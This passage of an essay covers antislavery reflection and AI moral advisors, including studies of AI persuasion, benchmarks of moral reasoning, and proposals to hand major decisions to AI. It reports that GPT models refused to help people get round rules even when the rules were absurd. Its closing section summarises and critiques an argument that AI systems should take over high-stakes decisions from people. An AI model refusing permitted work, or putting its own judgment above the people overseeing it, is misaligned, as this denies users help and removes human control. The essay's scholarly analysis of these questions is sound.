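The campaigners' own reflection stopped well short of equality. Brown says that hardly any of them asked enslaved people what they wanted, and that nearly all Europeans still believed in racial inferiority. Jorati (2024) explains in *The Effects of Slavery on Enslaved People and Eighteenth-Century Antislavery Arguments* that many antislavery writers answered the claim that Black people were naturally inferior by saying that slavery had damaged their minds. Some then used this supposed damage as a reason not to free them immediately.

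Ottobah Cugoano, who had been enslaved in the Caribbean and was living in London, published a book in 1787 that called for the total abolition of slavery. That same year, the British committee decided to attack only the slave trade. Cugoano argued partly from his own experience, so his case supports Anderson's claim that people wronged by a practice can see what others miss. He also argued from scripture and natural rights, so his case is an example of reflection too.

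## Using AI to help people reflect on moral questions

Opponents of the British slave trade needed speaking tours, books and drawings to present facts and objections to people who had not considered them. A chatbot can now present them to anyone with a phone. Philosophers use the term "artificial moral advisor" for an AI system built or used to give moral advice. Whether such a system makes a user's moral beliefs more accurate depends on what it does with her own views and whether she weighs its reasons or simply accepts its answer.

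### Three designs

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, tested people on an everyday dilemma. Suppose Nadia has agreed to sell her old laptop to her uncle for $200, then learns she could get $300 for it online. She could consult three kinds of advisor.

| Design | What Nadia puts in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor that applies her principles | Her principles and the facts | A verdict that follows from them |
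| Socratic questioner | Her opinion and her reasons for it | More questions, and no verdict |
| Tool that sets out both sides | The question | Arguments for each answer |

In 2018 the philosophers Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed an AI advisor that applies the user's own principles. They thought people often fall short of their own standards because they overlook facts, reason badly or give in to bias. Nadia might tell the advisor that promises to relatives matter more to her than small gains. It would check what similar laptops sell for and advise her to honour the deal. If she had put her finances first, it would advise her to sell online.

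This advice can be no better than the principles behind it. Someone whose principles are consistently bigoted would get bigoted advice, which is a serious limit if moral realism is true. A constructivist like Street has less reason to object.

Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed an AI system that asks Socratic questions in 2020. It might ask Nadia whether her uncle had passed up another laptop because of her promise, and how she would feel if he backed out after finding a laptop for $150. She would still have to decide for herself. But whoever designs the questions influences what she thinks about. A system that asked only what she could do with an extra $100 would steer her towards selling online without recommending it.

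If Nadia used a tool that sets out both sides, she would read that her uncle relied on her word and that he might not mind if she explained. She would see reasons she might have missed, but would get no help weighing them.

### CONSIDER, a tool for divisive moral issues

*Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes CONSIDER, a prototype built for disputes over issues such as abortion, immigration and war. In these disputes, people treat their positions as part of who they are, and there is often no principled middle ground. Opponents also disagree about which evidence to trust and may try to silence each other. Many people respond by avoiding the subject.

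Other researchers have built chatbots to reduce polarisation, and count it as a success when someone moves towards the middle of a scale. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues object that a person who moves from 7 to 4 on immigration may have reconsidered, but she may also be tired or deferring to the chatbot. They think advisors that help people reason from their own values are also insufficient, because people in these disputes have different values. They take their aim from John Stuart Mill, who gave three reasons for engaging with opponents: they may be right, they may be partly right, and even if they are wrong, arguing with them helps people understand their own position.

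A session with CONSIDER has five stages:

1. The user picks a topic and narrows it to a specific question, such as whether a particular act in a war was justified.
2. An AI agent asks what she believes, why, and how strongly, then writes a summary for her to confirm or correct.
3. A separate agent uses the summary to write a profile of a realistic opponent, including the commitments this opponent would never give up.
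4. Another agent argues with her from that profile, and tries to locate whether they disagree about facts or values.
5. Further agents analyse the transcript. They list points of agreement and disagreement, identify the values that came up, and assess how far she acknowledged uncertainty and took objections seriously.

The designers fix the opponent's profile before the argument starts because chatbots tend to drift towards telling users what they want to hear. An opponent invented during the conversation might just negate the user's own statements.

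Sixteen experts tried CONSIDER in February 2026 and discussed its risks. Users might come to prefer arguing with a machine to arguing with people, adopt its summaries of their values as their own, or treat the exchange as a contest to win. Being challenged might harden their views or distress them. The opponents CONSIDER generates might represent only a narrow range of moral outlooks, and it might encourage people to look for technical solutions to social problems.

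Hohnen-Ford and colleagues have not yet tested whether CONSIDER clarifies anyone's values, so the case for it rests on its design. Reflection has its best record where moral mistakes depend on factual ones, and CONSIDER will miss many of these because it can't search for evidence. Its measure of humility is also a questionable sign of good reasoning, since someone who refused to concede that slavery might be acceptable could get a low score without having made any mistake.

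### Whether people weigh the reasons or defer

In 2023 Sebastian Krügel and colleagues found that ready-made chatbot advice influenced people's judgements about trolley cases. Landes and colleagues then showed 189 British adults six everyday dilemmas, each with four sentences of advice that favoured either the selfish or the altruistic option. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, but half of the participants thought it came from a philosopher with a PhD. On a 100-point scale, those who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than those who read altruistic advice. The supposed author made no significant difference, even though people rated the philosopher as more reliable.

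In the next experiment, 490 people first tried an advisor that gave either useful or absurd advice. When one person asked about colleagues who weren't doing their share, the absurd version recommended daily interpretive dance. On a scale from −50 to 50, people rated the quality of the useful version at 38 and the absurd one at −33. Both versions then gave the same sensible-sounding advice about a dilemma like Nadia's, and people found it equally persuasive whichever version it came from.

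A third experiment, with 663 people, varied the reasons given for a recommendation. Everyone was advised to take the selfish option. One group also read plausible reasons for it, another read a neutral restatement of the dilemma, and another read nonsense, such as a claim that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated. The plausible reasons were no more persuasive than the restatement, while the nonsense moved people about seven points away from the selfish option. Landes and colleagues conclude that people follow moral advice when it seems good enough, without being convinced by the reasons.

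This conclusion goes a little beyond the evidence. The restatement mentioned the $300 offer, which is the main reason for breaking the promise, and the plausible reasons mostly elaborated on what someone could do with another $100. People had already judged the dilemma once, so they had probably thought of this. The experiment doesn't show that they would ignore a reason they hadn't considered. A better test would supply a fact or objection that most people overlook.

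Other findings are mixed on whether reasons make advice more persuasive. Krügel and colleagues reported in 2026 that adding a short justification didn't make advice on a sacrificial dilemma more persuasive. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), by contrast, found that AI recommendations with reasons influenced moral judgements about as much as social pressure from other people, and that recommendations without reasons had less influence.

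### How long the changes last

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, instructed one version of GPT-4o to reason from moral rules and another to reason as a utilitarian. The 124 people in their first experiment judged 20 dilemmas alone, discussed them with one of the bots a week later, and judged them alone again two weeks after that. The researchers measured concern for outcomes and objection to harm separately, using the method Conway and Gawronski applied to paired dilemmas.

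The rule-based bot strengthened people's objection to harm, and the utilitarian bot strengthened their concern for outcomes. Immediately afterwards, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in objection to harm and 0.98 in concern for outcomes. Two weeks later, the gaps were still 0.53 and 0.73. These lasting differences seem to reflect more than momentary politeness towards a chatbot, although people judged the same dilemmas each time and some may have remembered and repeated their answers.

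If each dilemma has one correct verdict, the bots can't both have made people's verdicts more accurate. Suppose everyone starts with a concern for outcomes (*U*) of 20% and an objection to harm (*D*) of 75%. In Conway and Gawronski's model, they reject 60% of the killings that would have the best outcome. If the rule-based bot raises *D* to 85%, its users reject 68%. If the utilitarian bot raises *U* to 30%, its users reject 52.5%. The gap between the groups is 15.5 percentage points, and their average error rate is at least half of that, so at least 7.75% of these verdicts are wrong, whichever bot had the better theory.

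The second experiment, with 274 Americans, suggests that this influence extends to topics the bots never mentioned. After discussing the dilemmas, people gave their views on 11 new policies. The rule-based bot strengthened objection to harm, and the researchers' analysis linked this to less willingness to vote for each of the policies, including abortion rights, gun restrictions and the death penalty. Few moral outlooks would lead someone to oppose all three. Lyu and colleagues think people had become more reluctant to endorse any change that might violate a moral rule, which is different from understanding better what is wrong with each policy.

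*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller experiment with 53 young adults. Participants rated the immorality of acts such as promoting an incompetent relative, on a scale from 1 to 9. A chatbot then argued for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below. Among participants whom it pushed toward leniency on some acts and strictness on others, low ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on average and high ones fell from 7.5 to 7.1. Both shifts were still present two weeks later. Participants rated this chatbot no more convincing than one that made neutral conversation.

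Extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people repeat them, even if nobody has argued with them. The chatbot always pushed in that direction, so some of the change may be chance. The stable ratings in the neutral condition don't exclude this, because they are averages of high and low ratings, and movements in opposite directions would cancel out. Teng and colleagues say further analyses ruled out this explanation. The result would have been more convincing if the chatbot had sometimes pushed people away from the middle.

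### What people think of the advice

People may like a machine's moral advice even if they dislike the idea of getting it. In a 2025 experiment by Danica Dillion and colleagues, people rated GPT-4o's moral advice as more moral, thoughtful and correct than advice from the ethicist who writes a *New York Times* advice column. Dolan's *AI-generated moral advice seen as superior to human answers, study finds* (2024) reported a similar preference with earlier models.

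Such ratings are weak evidence that the advice is correct. In the first experiment by Landes and colleagues, people rated the quality of altruistic advice at 79 out of 100 on average and selfish advice at 39, although the same model had written both. They may have been right to rate the selfish advice lower, but they were judging its conclusion at least as much as its reasoning. A chatbot that gives answers most people already accept can therefore get higher ratings than an ethicist who gives a correct but unwelcome answer.

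Trust depends partly on which moral theory people think the advisor holds. Simon Myers and Jim Everett found that people expect AI advisors to be more utilitarian than human ones and distrust utilitarian advisors. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* connects this result with discomfort at utilitarian reasoning. In an experiment with 6,896 people in 12 countries, *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) found that participants generally trusted human advisors more. They still adjusted their judgements towards AI advice, especially when it was deontological, so distrusting an AI advisor doesn't protect users much from its influence.

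An AI that questions people well may also be less pleasant to talk to. *The Art of Midwifery in LLMs* (2026) compares several personas for AI moral assistants and reports that a Socratic one did well on reasoning but poorly on responding to emotion. If people choose advisors by how they feel during the conversation, they may avoid the kind that makes them think hardest.

### Telling better reasoning from stronger persuasion

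AI systems can now persuade people better than skilled human arguers, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it with an AI system or a human. Elite competitive debaters, who had picked and researched the topics and could win £1,000, shifted opinions by 8.3 points, and AI shifted them by 4.6 points more. In the fourth experiment, AI raised people's donations to Save the Children by 21 pence out of a possible pound, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

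AI's advantage seems to come from quantity. It wrote 294 words per message and responded almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it was no more persuasive than coached debaters. The limit also cut checkable factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the conditions, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People could also barely detect inaccuracy, since the share of false claims was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with their impression that their partner had lied or made things up.

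These were policy questions, not moral dilemmas, but the result raises a problem for anyone who changes her moral views after talking to a chatbot. Being convinced of a conclusion is evidence for it only if the arguer would have been less likely to convince her if it were false. Suppose she initially thinks the conclusion is as likely to be true as false, and the arguer has a chance *t* of convincing her if it is true and a chance *f* if it is false. Once she is convinced, the probability that it is true is *t*/(*t* + *f*). The table uses invented figures.

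| Arguer | Convinces her if true (*t*) | Convinces her if false (*f*) | Probability it is true, once she is convinced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debater | 30% | 15% | 67% |
| More persuasive AI | 48% | 40% | 55% |
| AI that can argue anything equally well | 48% | 48% | 50% |

The AI systems in the table change her mind more often than the debater does, but each change is weaker evidence. She can't observe *t* and *f* directly, but she can get some idea of the difference between them. After a chatbot persuades her, she could start a new conversation and ask it to argue the opposite with equal effort. If that persuades her too, she has learned more about the chatbot's skill than about the question. The test is imperfect because the argument she hears first may influence her more, as with Leila's two books. To check for this, a friend could read the arguments in the other order.

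She could also ask for the single best reason in 50 words, so that the number of claims doesn't sway her, and then look up any factual claim that reason depends on. Checking facts won't settle a disagreement about values, but it would show her how much of the case depended on values, which is easy to lose track of among 37 claims.

Another possible safeguard is to wait and see whether a changed belief lasts. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A belief that fades so quickly probably never had much support from the person's other beliefs. But lasting change isn't a sign of truth, since both of Lyu and colleagues' bots produced it.

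Researchers could estimate *t* and *f* by taking questions with known answers and having AI argue for the right answer with some people and the wrong answer with others. If AI persuaded people of the right answer much more easily, this would be some evidence that they can recognise good reasoning by AI, though they might not be able to do so in ethics.

### Loss of skill, deference and shared bias

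In *Rage Against the Authority Machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai discuss the worry that people who rely on AI for moral answers will lose the ability to find their own. They compare these people to drivers who depend on satellite navigation and get worse at finding their way. The comparison is suggestive, but it isn't evidence that moral skill fades in the same way.

Relying on an advisor might make people's judgements more accurate even if it weakens their own moral skill. Suppose Nadia answers 70% of moral questions correctly on her own, and an advisor answers 80% correctly. After years of following it, her unaided accuracy falls to 60%, but she can consult it on nine questions out of ten. Her overall accuracy is then 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 60% = 78%, up from 70%. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai would still object, because they think moral skill is valuable in itself and that an advisor improves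 people only if it improves their motives. A practical objection is that Nadia needs her own judgement to notice when the advisor is wrong, so she is less likely to catch its errors as that judgement weakens.

Their solution is for AI to inspire people instead of acting as an authority. They imagine a biologist, Sonja, whose colleague always jokes that she has botched the statistics in her latest paper. One day the joke makes her think back over her draft, and she finds a real mistake. Her colleague didn't know about the mistake, so she wasn't relying on his knowledge. An AI system could similarly prompt someone to notice a moral mistake even if nobody had reason to trust it, so they favour Socratic advisors. Relying on a machine doesn't always make people less skilled, since professional Go players improved after studying how AI programs play, although Go players can find out whether a new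 move wins games.

People defer to physicists about states of matter, and few object. Many philosophers do object to deference in ethics, because someone who thinks eating meat is wrong only because her professor said so doesn't understand why it is wrong. A realist could reply that her belief may still be true, and that deferring to a reliable advisor would make her more accurate. This again raises McGrath's question of how anyone could recognise a reliable advisor. The experiments suggest that people hardly try, since a record of absurd advice didn't make them resist the next recommendation. They did reject obvious nonsense, which gives them some protection, but not against errors that sound sensible.

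Errors matter more when many people rely on the same advisor. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, reports that models including ChatGPT, Claude and Llama consistently favoured inaction in moral dilemmas and answered "no" more often than "yes". If a million people consult a biased model and come to agree, their agreement is no better evidence than the model's answer. Using several models helps only if their biases differ, and these models were biased in the same direction.

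One reply is that people have always picked up the same biases from shared teachers and books, and that a model is easier to test than a culture. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues recommend measuring models' moral and political leanings and training them on feedback from a wider range of people. Users can also do some testing. Nadia could ask in one conversation whether she should keep her promise, and in another whether she should break it. If the model answers "no" both times, she knows that at least one answer is wrong, even if she doesn't know which.

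### Tools for ethicists and philosophers

Some philosophers want to use AI in their own research. *Doing Ethics with AI*, by Ghose, Rasaee and colleagues including Peter Singer and Julian Savulescu, proposes "computer-aided ethics", which would use computers to analyse what to do in practical cases. One of its procedures collects possible policies for a scenario from the public, experts and ethical theories. It scores how well each pair of policies agrees, adds up each policy's scores, and selects the policy with the highest total as the most coherently justified.

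Suppose the public thinks Nadia should honour the original price, an expert thinks she may sell online, and a theory recommends a compromise, asking her uncle for $250. If the compromise scores 60 out of 100 for agreement with each of the other policies, and they score 10 with each other, the compromise gets 120 and each of the others 70. It wins even if the public and the expert both think it is wrong. The procedure could help a committee find a policy that people can live with, but as a guide to moral truth it has the weakness that Kelly and McGrath found in reflective equilibrium. Singer's support for it is surprising, given his earlier doubts about building theories to match common judgements.

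In *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI*, Clay and Ontiveros compare AI's potential effect on philosophy to that of writing. They describe tools that would recommend and summarise literature, map how positions are related, simulate a philosopher such as Philippa Foot, put arguments into formal logic and work out what follows from thousands of claims. They argue that philosophers with these tools would be better at finding objections and detecting errors, and therefore significantly more likely to reach true views.

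That inference is the weakest part of their argument. Philosophers already have plenty of objections, and they often respond by refining their theories instead of giving them up. A reasoning tool could find the contradiction among Maria's three beliefs about eating meat. If she had ten separate contradictions like this, it could list 3¹⁰, or 59,049, ways to resolve them by giving up one belief from each. It would need a further guide to moral truth to tell her which to choose.

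AI tools have a better chance of correcting mistakes that philosophers can recognise once someone points them out, such as an argument that uses a word in two senses or relies on an outdated experiment. They could also help with order effects, which philosophers don't avoid by reflecting. A program could show the same cases to different philosophers in different orders and warn them which verdicts depend on the order before anyone builds a theory on those verdicts.

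## Whether AI systems could find moral answers that people have missed

Some researchers hope that future AI systems will go beyond catching philosophers' mistakes and work out the right answers to moral questions themselves, including answers that people have overlooked or rejected.

The main difficulty is that nobody can check most philosophical answers. In mathematics, a computer program can check a proof line by line if it is written in a suitable formal language, and AI's recent gains in the subject have often been on problems where some such check was possible. If a system has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each of 500 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%, and the checker will identify any correct proof. Suppose the system has the same chance of writing a correct argument about whether it is good to create additional happy people.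 After 500 attempts it will almost certainly have written one, but nobody will be able to tell which it is.

Developers also use such checks to train models, rewarding the attempts that pass. Without a check, they have to reward something else, such as human readers' approval.

### How well current models reason about morality

*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers that tested the moral competence of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. In 52 of them (75%), researchers compared a model's judgements with reference answers, which often came from crowd workers or experts. Such a test can't reveal a moral discovery. If all the crowd workers shared an error, a model that avoided it would lose marks, just as an opponent of slavery would have done badly on a test marked by slaveholders.

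Snoswell and colleagues object to these tests because they think reasonable people disagree about most complex moral questions, so researchers usually have no settled truth to score against. They would rather test whether a model's verdicts fall within an acceptable range, whether it gives adequate reasons, and whether it treats similar cases alike. They also found that nearly all the tests used tidy cases in which researchers had already picked out the morally important facts. Only three papers tested whether a model could detect that it needed more information, and none tested whether the reasons a model gave had produced its verdict.

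*MoReBench* (2025), a test by Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues, scores a model's reasoning instead of its verdict. It has 1,000 dilemmas, such as whether to eat an unappealing meal that a friend has cooked out of kindness. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote about 23,000 criteria for good reasoning about these cases and gave each a weight. Another AI model then judged which criteria a response met. On average, the models met about four-fifths of the criteria on avoiding harmful advice, but fewer than half of those on weighing conflicting considerations.

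Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that this result underrates the models. They asked models to write criteria, as the philosophers had done. On 100 of the dilemmas, the lists from three leading models covered 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points, while the same models' ordinary answers scored 68% to 72%. Zhu and Lazar also had AI models rewrite the 44% of the philosophers' criteria that GPT-5.4 judged too specific under *MoReBench*'s rules. With the revised criteria, the average score for the same answers from 13 models rose from 71 to 89.

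These results show that models can list most of the considerations philosophers raise, but listing them is easier than weighing them. The revised test also hardly distinguishes between models, since Gemma 3 4B, a very small one, scored 89.0 and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9. Either small models reason about these dilemmas almost as well as the best ones, or the rewritten criteria are too easy to meet.

Zhu and Lazar also counted the points that only one side made, which comes closer to testing whether models notice what people miss. Across 100 dilemmas and 11 models, 5,748 points came only from the model and 2,542 only from the philosopher. Models raised deception or manipulation 185 times when the philosopher hadn't, while philosophers raised it 23 times when the model hadn't. But many of the models' extra points were about how to present an answer, such as framing the dilemma in a balanced way, and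 each side made about as many unique points about consequences as the other. GPT-5.4 also helped to decide which points counted as unique, and its own lists had the highest ratio of model-only to philosopher-only points.

In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* (2026), the philosopher Seth Lazar reports that in further tests by his research group, models could identify the morally relevant facts in 1,000 cases even when the researchers surrounded those facts with irrelevant material. The models' verdicts may be less stable, since Zhu and Lazar cite research in which irrelevant emotional context shifted models' judgements by more than 30%. Many models were also poor at recognising when a rule doesn't deserve obedience. OpenAI's GPT models refused to help people get round a rule at nearly the same high rate whether the rule was reasonable or absurd.

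The group also tested whether models' preferences were coherent. For example, a model might choose between a fixed alternative and saving one life, then ten lives, then a hundred. As the number rises, it should choose to save the lives at least as often. The test used 100 such series of seven steps each. The best models scored between 70% and 80% for coherence, compared with 10% for a model not yet trained to be an assistant. Lazar had expected the best models to do better. He thinks they can now analyse a single written case about as well as experts, but that coherence across cases remains harder.

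Lazar didn't design his tests to find out whether models reach true moral conclusions, because he doesn't assume that dilemmas have objectively right answers. *MoReBench* has the same limit. When experts wrote high-quality arguments for opposite conclusions about the same 30 dilemmas, the arguments for each side scored about equally well. This is sensible for a test of reasoning, but it means a high score is little evidence that a conclusion is true.

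### The case for optimism

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog wrote the essay *Can AI do philosophy?* as a visiting scholar at Forethought. He thinks there is about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions. He thinks current models answer philosophical questions worse than doctoral students but better than most undergraduates. Even if AI never finds all the right answers, he expects it to get closer to them than people do.

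He gives three main reasons. Philosophers rarely need physical experiments, so AI systems could do philosophy very quickly. People also know many things they can't directly verify, such as that the universe wasn't created five minutes ago with the appearance of age, and whatever ability lets them do so could probably work in a machine too. Evolution gave people this ability without selecting for it, but developers could try to build it deliberately. Finally, advanced AI would provide an enormous amount of intelligent labour for inventing better methods.

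Speed helps least, because philosophers' disagreements about ethics don't come from a lack of time to write arguments. The comparison with human knowledge is better, but it is most convincing for beliefs that hardly anyone disputes. Street and Hayward doubt whether people also know the answers to hard moral questions, and a model that learned its moral intuitions from human writing would inherit any errors in them. AI systems might invent better methods, but Bentham's Bulldog concedes that they might already need to be good at answering unverifiable questions to design a method for answering them.

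He also considers whether general intelligence might bring philosophical ability with it. It could, but he allows that greater intelligence might only make a system's beliefs more coherent, in which case a system that started with mistaken beliefs would remain mistaken.

### Philosophers grade AI systems, which then grade their successors

One of his two main proposals relies on the idea that recognising good philosophy is easier than producing it. Many philosophers can see that Derek Parfit's work is excellent although they couldn't have written it. The procedure would go like this:

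1. Philosophers grade AI systems on how well they reason, without rewarding them for agreeing with the graders.
2. Developers modify the systems to earn better grades, until they are somewhat better at philosophy than the people grading them.
3. These systems grade the next generation, which grades the one after it, and so on.
4. Developers do this with several separate lines of AI systems and put most trust in the answers on which they converge.

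One danger is that graders will reward fluency. Lazar warns that length and style often sway human raters, and detailed criteria don't entirely remove the problem. In several families of models, a smaller model beat the largest one on *MoReBench*, perhaps because it wrote out more of its reasoning and so had more chances to meet a criterion. *MoReBench* therefore includes a second score that corrects for length.

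Suppose a system's grade is the sum of a score for reasoning and a score for fluency. The two scores are independent and follow bell curves, with a standard deviation of 1 point for reasoning and 2 points for fluency. If developers pick a system whose grade is 5 points above average, its expected advantage in reasoning is only

5 × 1² / (1² + 2²) = 1 point,

and the other 4 points come from fluency. The new system is a better reasoner, but much less so than its grade suggests. If it then grades its successors by the same standard, the gap between apparent and real ability will keep growing.

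Better graders could reduce this problem, but they would still have to decide whether to reward a system's conclusions. If they ignore the conclusions, they may produce one system that argues brilliantly for utilitarianism and another that argues equally well for Kantianism, with no reason to prefer either. If they reward the conclusions they find plausible, the systems will learn the graders' opinions. Bentham's Bulldog recognises that skill might not lead to a single answer, but he replies that enough competence in biology lets people see that the theory of evolution is true, and that enough competence in philosophy may do the same for a moral theory. But biologists also had fossils and living species to examine, and skill in argument might not have been enough without them.

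Agreement among separately developed AI systems, like agreement among human judges, could help people choose between moral theories only if their errors are fairly independent. Systems trained on the same books and websites may make the same mistakes.

Researchers could test whether AI systems can reason beyond the moral outlook of their training texts. They might train a system only on texts written before 1600, have it reflect at length, and see whether it came to condemn slavery. There may not be enough text from that period to train a capable system, and the researchers would be judging the result by present values. Still, if the system only repeated the common opinions of 1600, we would have little reason to expect today's systems to reason beyond ours.

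### Trusting the methods that work on checkable questions

Bentham's Bulldog thinks a plan by the researcher Carl Shulman is arguably more promising. Developers would train several AI systems, all far more intelligent than people, to follow different rules for forming beliefs. One might prefer simple theories, for example, while another might give more weight to intuitions about particular cases. Researchers would test the systems on questions with checkable answers, in fields such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting. They would then ask the most accurate systems moral questions and trust their answers, perhaps combining the views of several.

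This resembles Sinhababu's proposal to judge a way of forming moral beliefs by its record on non-moral ones, and it has the same weakness. A method that works on one kind of question may not work on another. Suppose the winning system gets 80% of checkable questions right, and the moral question has two possible answers. Let *c* be the probability that the system's success carries over to ethics. If it doesn't carry over, suppose the system does no better than a coin toss. The probability that its moral answer is right is then

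0.8*c* + 0.5(1 − *c*) = 0.5 + 0.3*c*.

This comes to 65% if *c* is 50%, but only 53% if *c* is 10%. Testing the system on more forecasts would improve the 80% estimate, but it wouldn't reveal *c*.

*MoReBench* measures how well current AI models' moral reasoning meets philosophers' criteria, which isn't the same as finding moral truth. The models' scores were almost unrelated to their results on tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge, with correlations between about −0.25 and 0.22. But the comparison covered only 14 models, so it could easily have missed a moderate link.

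The checkable questions may also not test the rules that matter most in ethics. Suppose two systems reason identically about physics and the weather, but one trusts the intuition that a doctor must not kill a patient to save five others, and the other dismisses it. They could make the same forecasts and still give opposite moral advice. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that a system might need the right starting intuitions as well as the right method.

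He hopes superintelligent systems would at least lack common human biases, such as our failure to grasp very large numbers. This is the plan's most plausible benefit, because researchers can test for that failure and for order effects without a list of correct moral answers. A system free of both would have fewer sources of error than a person, even if nobody could tell how accurate its moral beliefs were overall.

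### Wei Dai and Joe Carlsmith on AI and philosophy

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, has long warned that AI may become powerful before anyone knows how to make it wise. In *The argument from philosophical difficulty* (Dai, 2019), he argues that people will have to solve many philosophical problems to direct humanity's future well, and that making AI safe won't solve all of them. He compares several ways this could go and thinks none of them is easy. For example, people might learn much more philosophy before developing AI further, or work out what good philosophical reasoning consists of and program it into an AI system.

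Dai calls the study of what philosophy is and how to do it well "metaphilosophy". He thinks we understand much better why scientific methods work than why philosophical ones do, if they do. That is a serious problem for Shulman's plan, because we can't judge whether a method will transfer to philosophy without some idea of what makes philosophical reasoning succeed. One reader of Dai's post *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* complained that the concept is hopelessly broad. But researchers could start with a narrower question, such as when an intuition about a case should outweigh a principle.

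In an interview with Forethought, Dai also discussed whether AI's skill in philosophy and strategy will inevitably lag behind its skill in coding, mathematics and science. One reason to expect a lag is that developers can check whether a program runs more easily than whether an answer is wise, so good code is easier to reward. Companies probably also earn more from better code than from better moral philosophy.

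Carlsmith argues in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026) that AI systems will face philosophical questions that people can't answer for them in advance. For example, an AI assistant might be able to predict exactly which true facts will change someone's mind, and would have to decide whether mentioning only those facts is manipulation. The ordinary concept of manipulation doesn't settle this, so the assistant has to extend the concept to a new kind of case. Carlsmith wants it to do so in a way that people would endorse on reflection, which he calls human-like philosophy.

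Carlsmith thinks advanced AI systems will probably, by default, become capable of reflecting as people would, but they would also need to be disposed to do so. He isn't trying to discover an independent moral truth, because he allows that the human way of reflecting may be only one of several. If reflection determines the moral answers, we should want an AI system that reflects as people would. If there is an independent truth that human reflection tends to miss, such a system might miss it too. Carlsmith's approach would still make AI systems less likely to act on a concept of harm or honesty that people would find alien.

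### Handing major decisions to AI

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that people should eventually let AI systems make most high-stakes decisions. He has in mind systems that would keep examining their values and change them in response to good arguments. He expects AI to become more virtuous, more intelligent and faster than people. He thinks people seldom act on moral arguments they find inconvenient, so it wouldn't be enough for AI to only advise them.

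He thinks so much depends on these decisions because plausible moral theories disagree enormously about the best future. On totalism, a population's value is the sum of everyone's welfare. On a critical-level theory, each life's value is its welfare minus some threshold, so an extra life adds value only if its welfare is above that threshold. Suppose a future has a trillion people, each with a welfare of 1, where 0 means that a life is neither good nor bad for the person living it. On totalism, this future is worth plus one trillion. On a critical-level theory with a threshold of 2, each life is worth 1 − 2 = −1, so the same future is worth minus one trillion.

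If there is a true moral theory, he would have the AI systems find and follow it. If there isn't, he would have them work out a compromise between the theories that people would hold after ideal reflection. Anthropic has published similar hopes for its AI model, Claude. It wants Claude to follow the true universal ethics if one exists, and otherwise to follow whatever consensus would emerge as humanity's moral traditions develop. If neither exists, Anthropic wants Claude to follow the company's stated ideals, as people committed to them would refine them.

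Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a future governed by compromise would have less than a tenth of the value of an ideal one, and that a future nobody deliberately guides would have less than a tenth of the value of the compromise. On these figures, handing over looks attractive even if it would probably fail. Let *G* be the value of the future if the handover goes well, *B* its value if the handover goes badly, and *H* its value if people stay in control. Handing over has the higher expected value if its chance of going well is greater than

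(*H* − *B*) / (*G* − *B*).

In the table, a good compromise counts as 10. The 1 in two of the rows is based on his guess, and the other figures are invented.

| People stay in control (*H*) | Handover goes well (*G*) | Handover goes badly (*B*) | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10% |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 10 | −100 | 92% |

The last row could describe AI systems that fill the universe with lives they wrongly think are worth creating. The case for handing over to AI systems therefore depends on how bad a failure could be and how well people could manage without doing so. No one can estimate either with much confidence.

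Bentham's Bulldog would hand major decisions over to AI systems only after seeing strong evidence that they have no hidden aims, are good at philosophy, have stable preferences and won't make their current values permanent. The systems should also be far more intelligent than people and have a record of good decisions in less important matters, such as running a company. Before the full handover, people would make major decisions in consultation with AI for some time.

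Most of these conditions are sensible, but the one about philosophy is hard to apply. He suggests asking professional philosophers whether AI systems are better than the best humans, which brings back the problem of graders who reward fluency. He also wants the systems to hold some moral views that people reject. If a system ranked the suffering of wild animals as the most important moral problem, that could be a discovery or the result of faulty training. A record of running companies well wouldn't help people decide which.

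A common objection is that people would lose their say over the future. He replies that most future beings may be digital minds, conscious beings that exist in computers, and that denying them political rights would exclude far more beings than handing control to AI systems would. People could also keep control of the solar system while AI systems decided what to do with the rest of the universe. The first reply works only if minds in computers can be conscious, which philosophers haven't settled. If they can't, giving them votes would take power from people without benefiting anyone. The compromise over space is easier to accept, though people would have to trust the AI systems to keep to it.

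Companies or governments might also build AI systems that serve their own interests. Bentham's Bulldog suggests an international project to build the systems, or a rule that models from several leading companies must agree on a plan before anyone carries it out. Such a rule would protect well against one company's deliberate bias, but much less well against moral errors that all the models had learned from the same texts.

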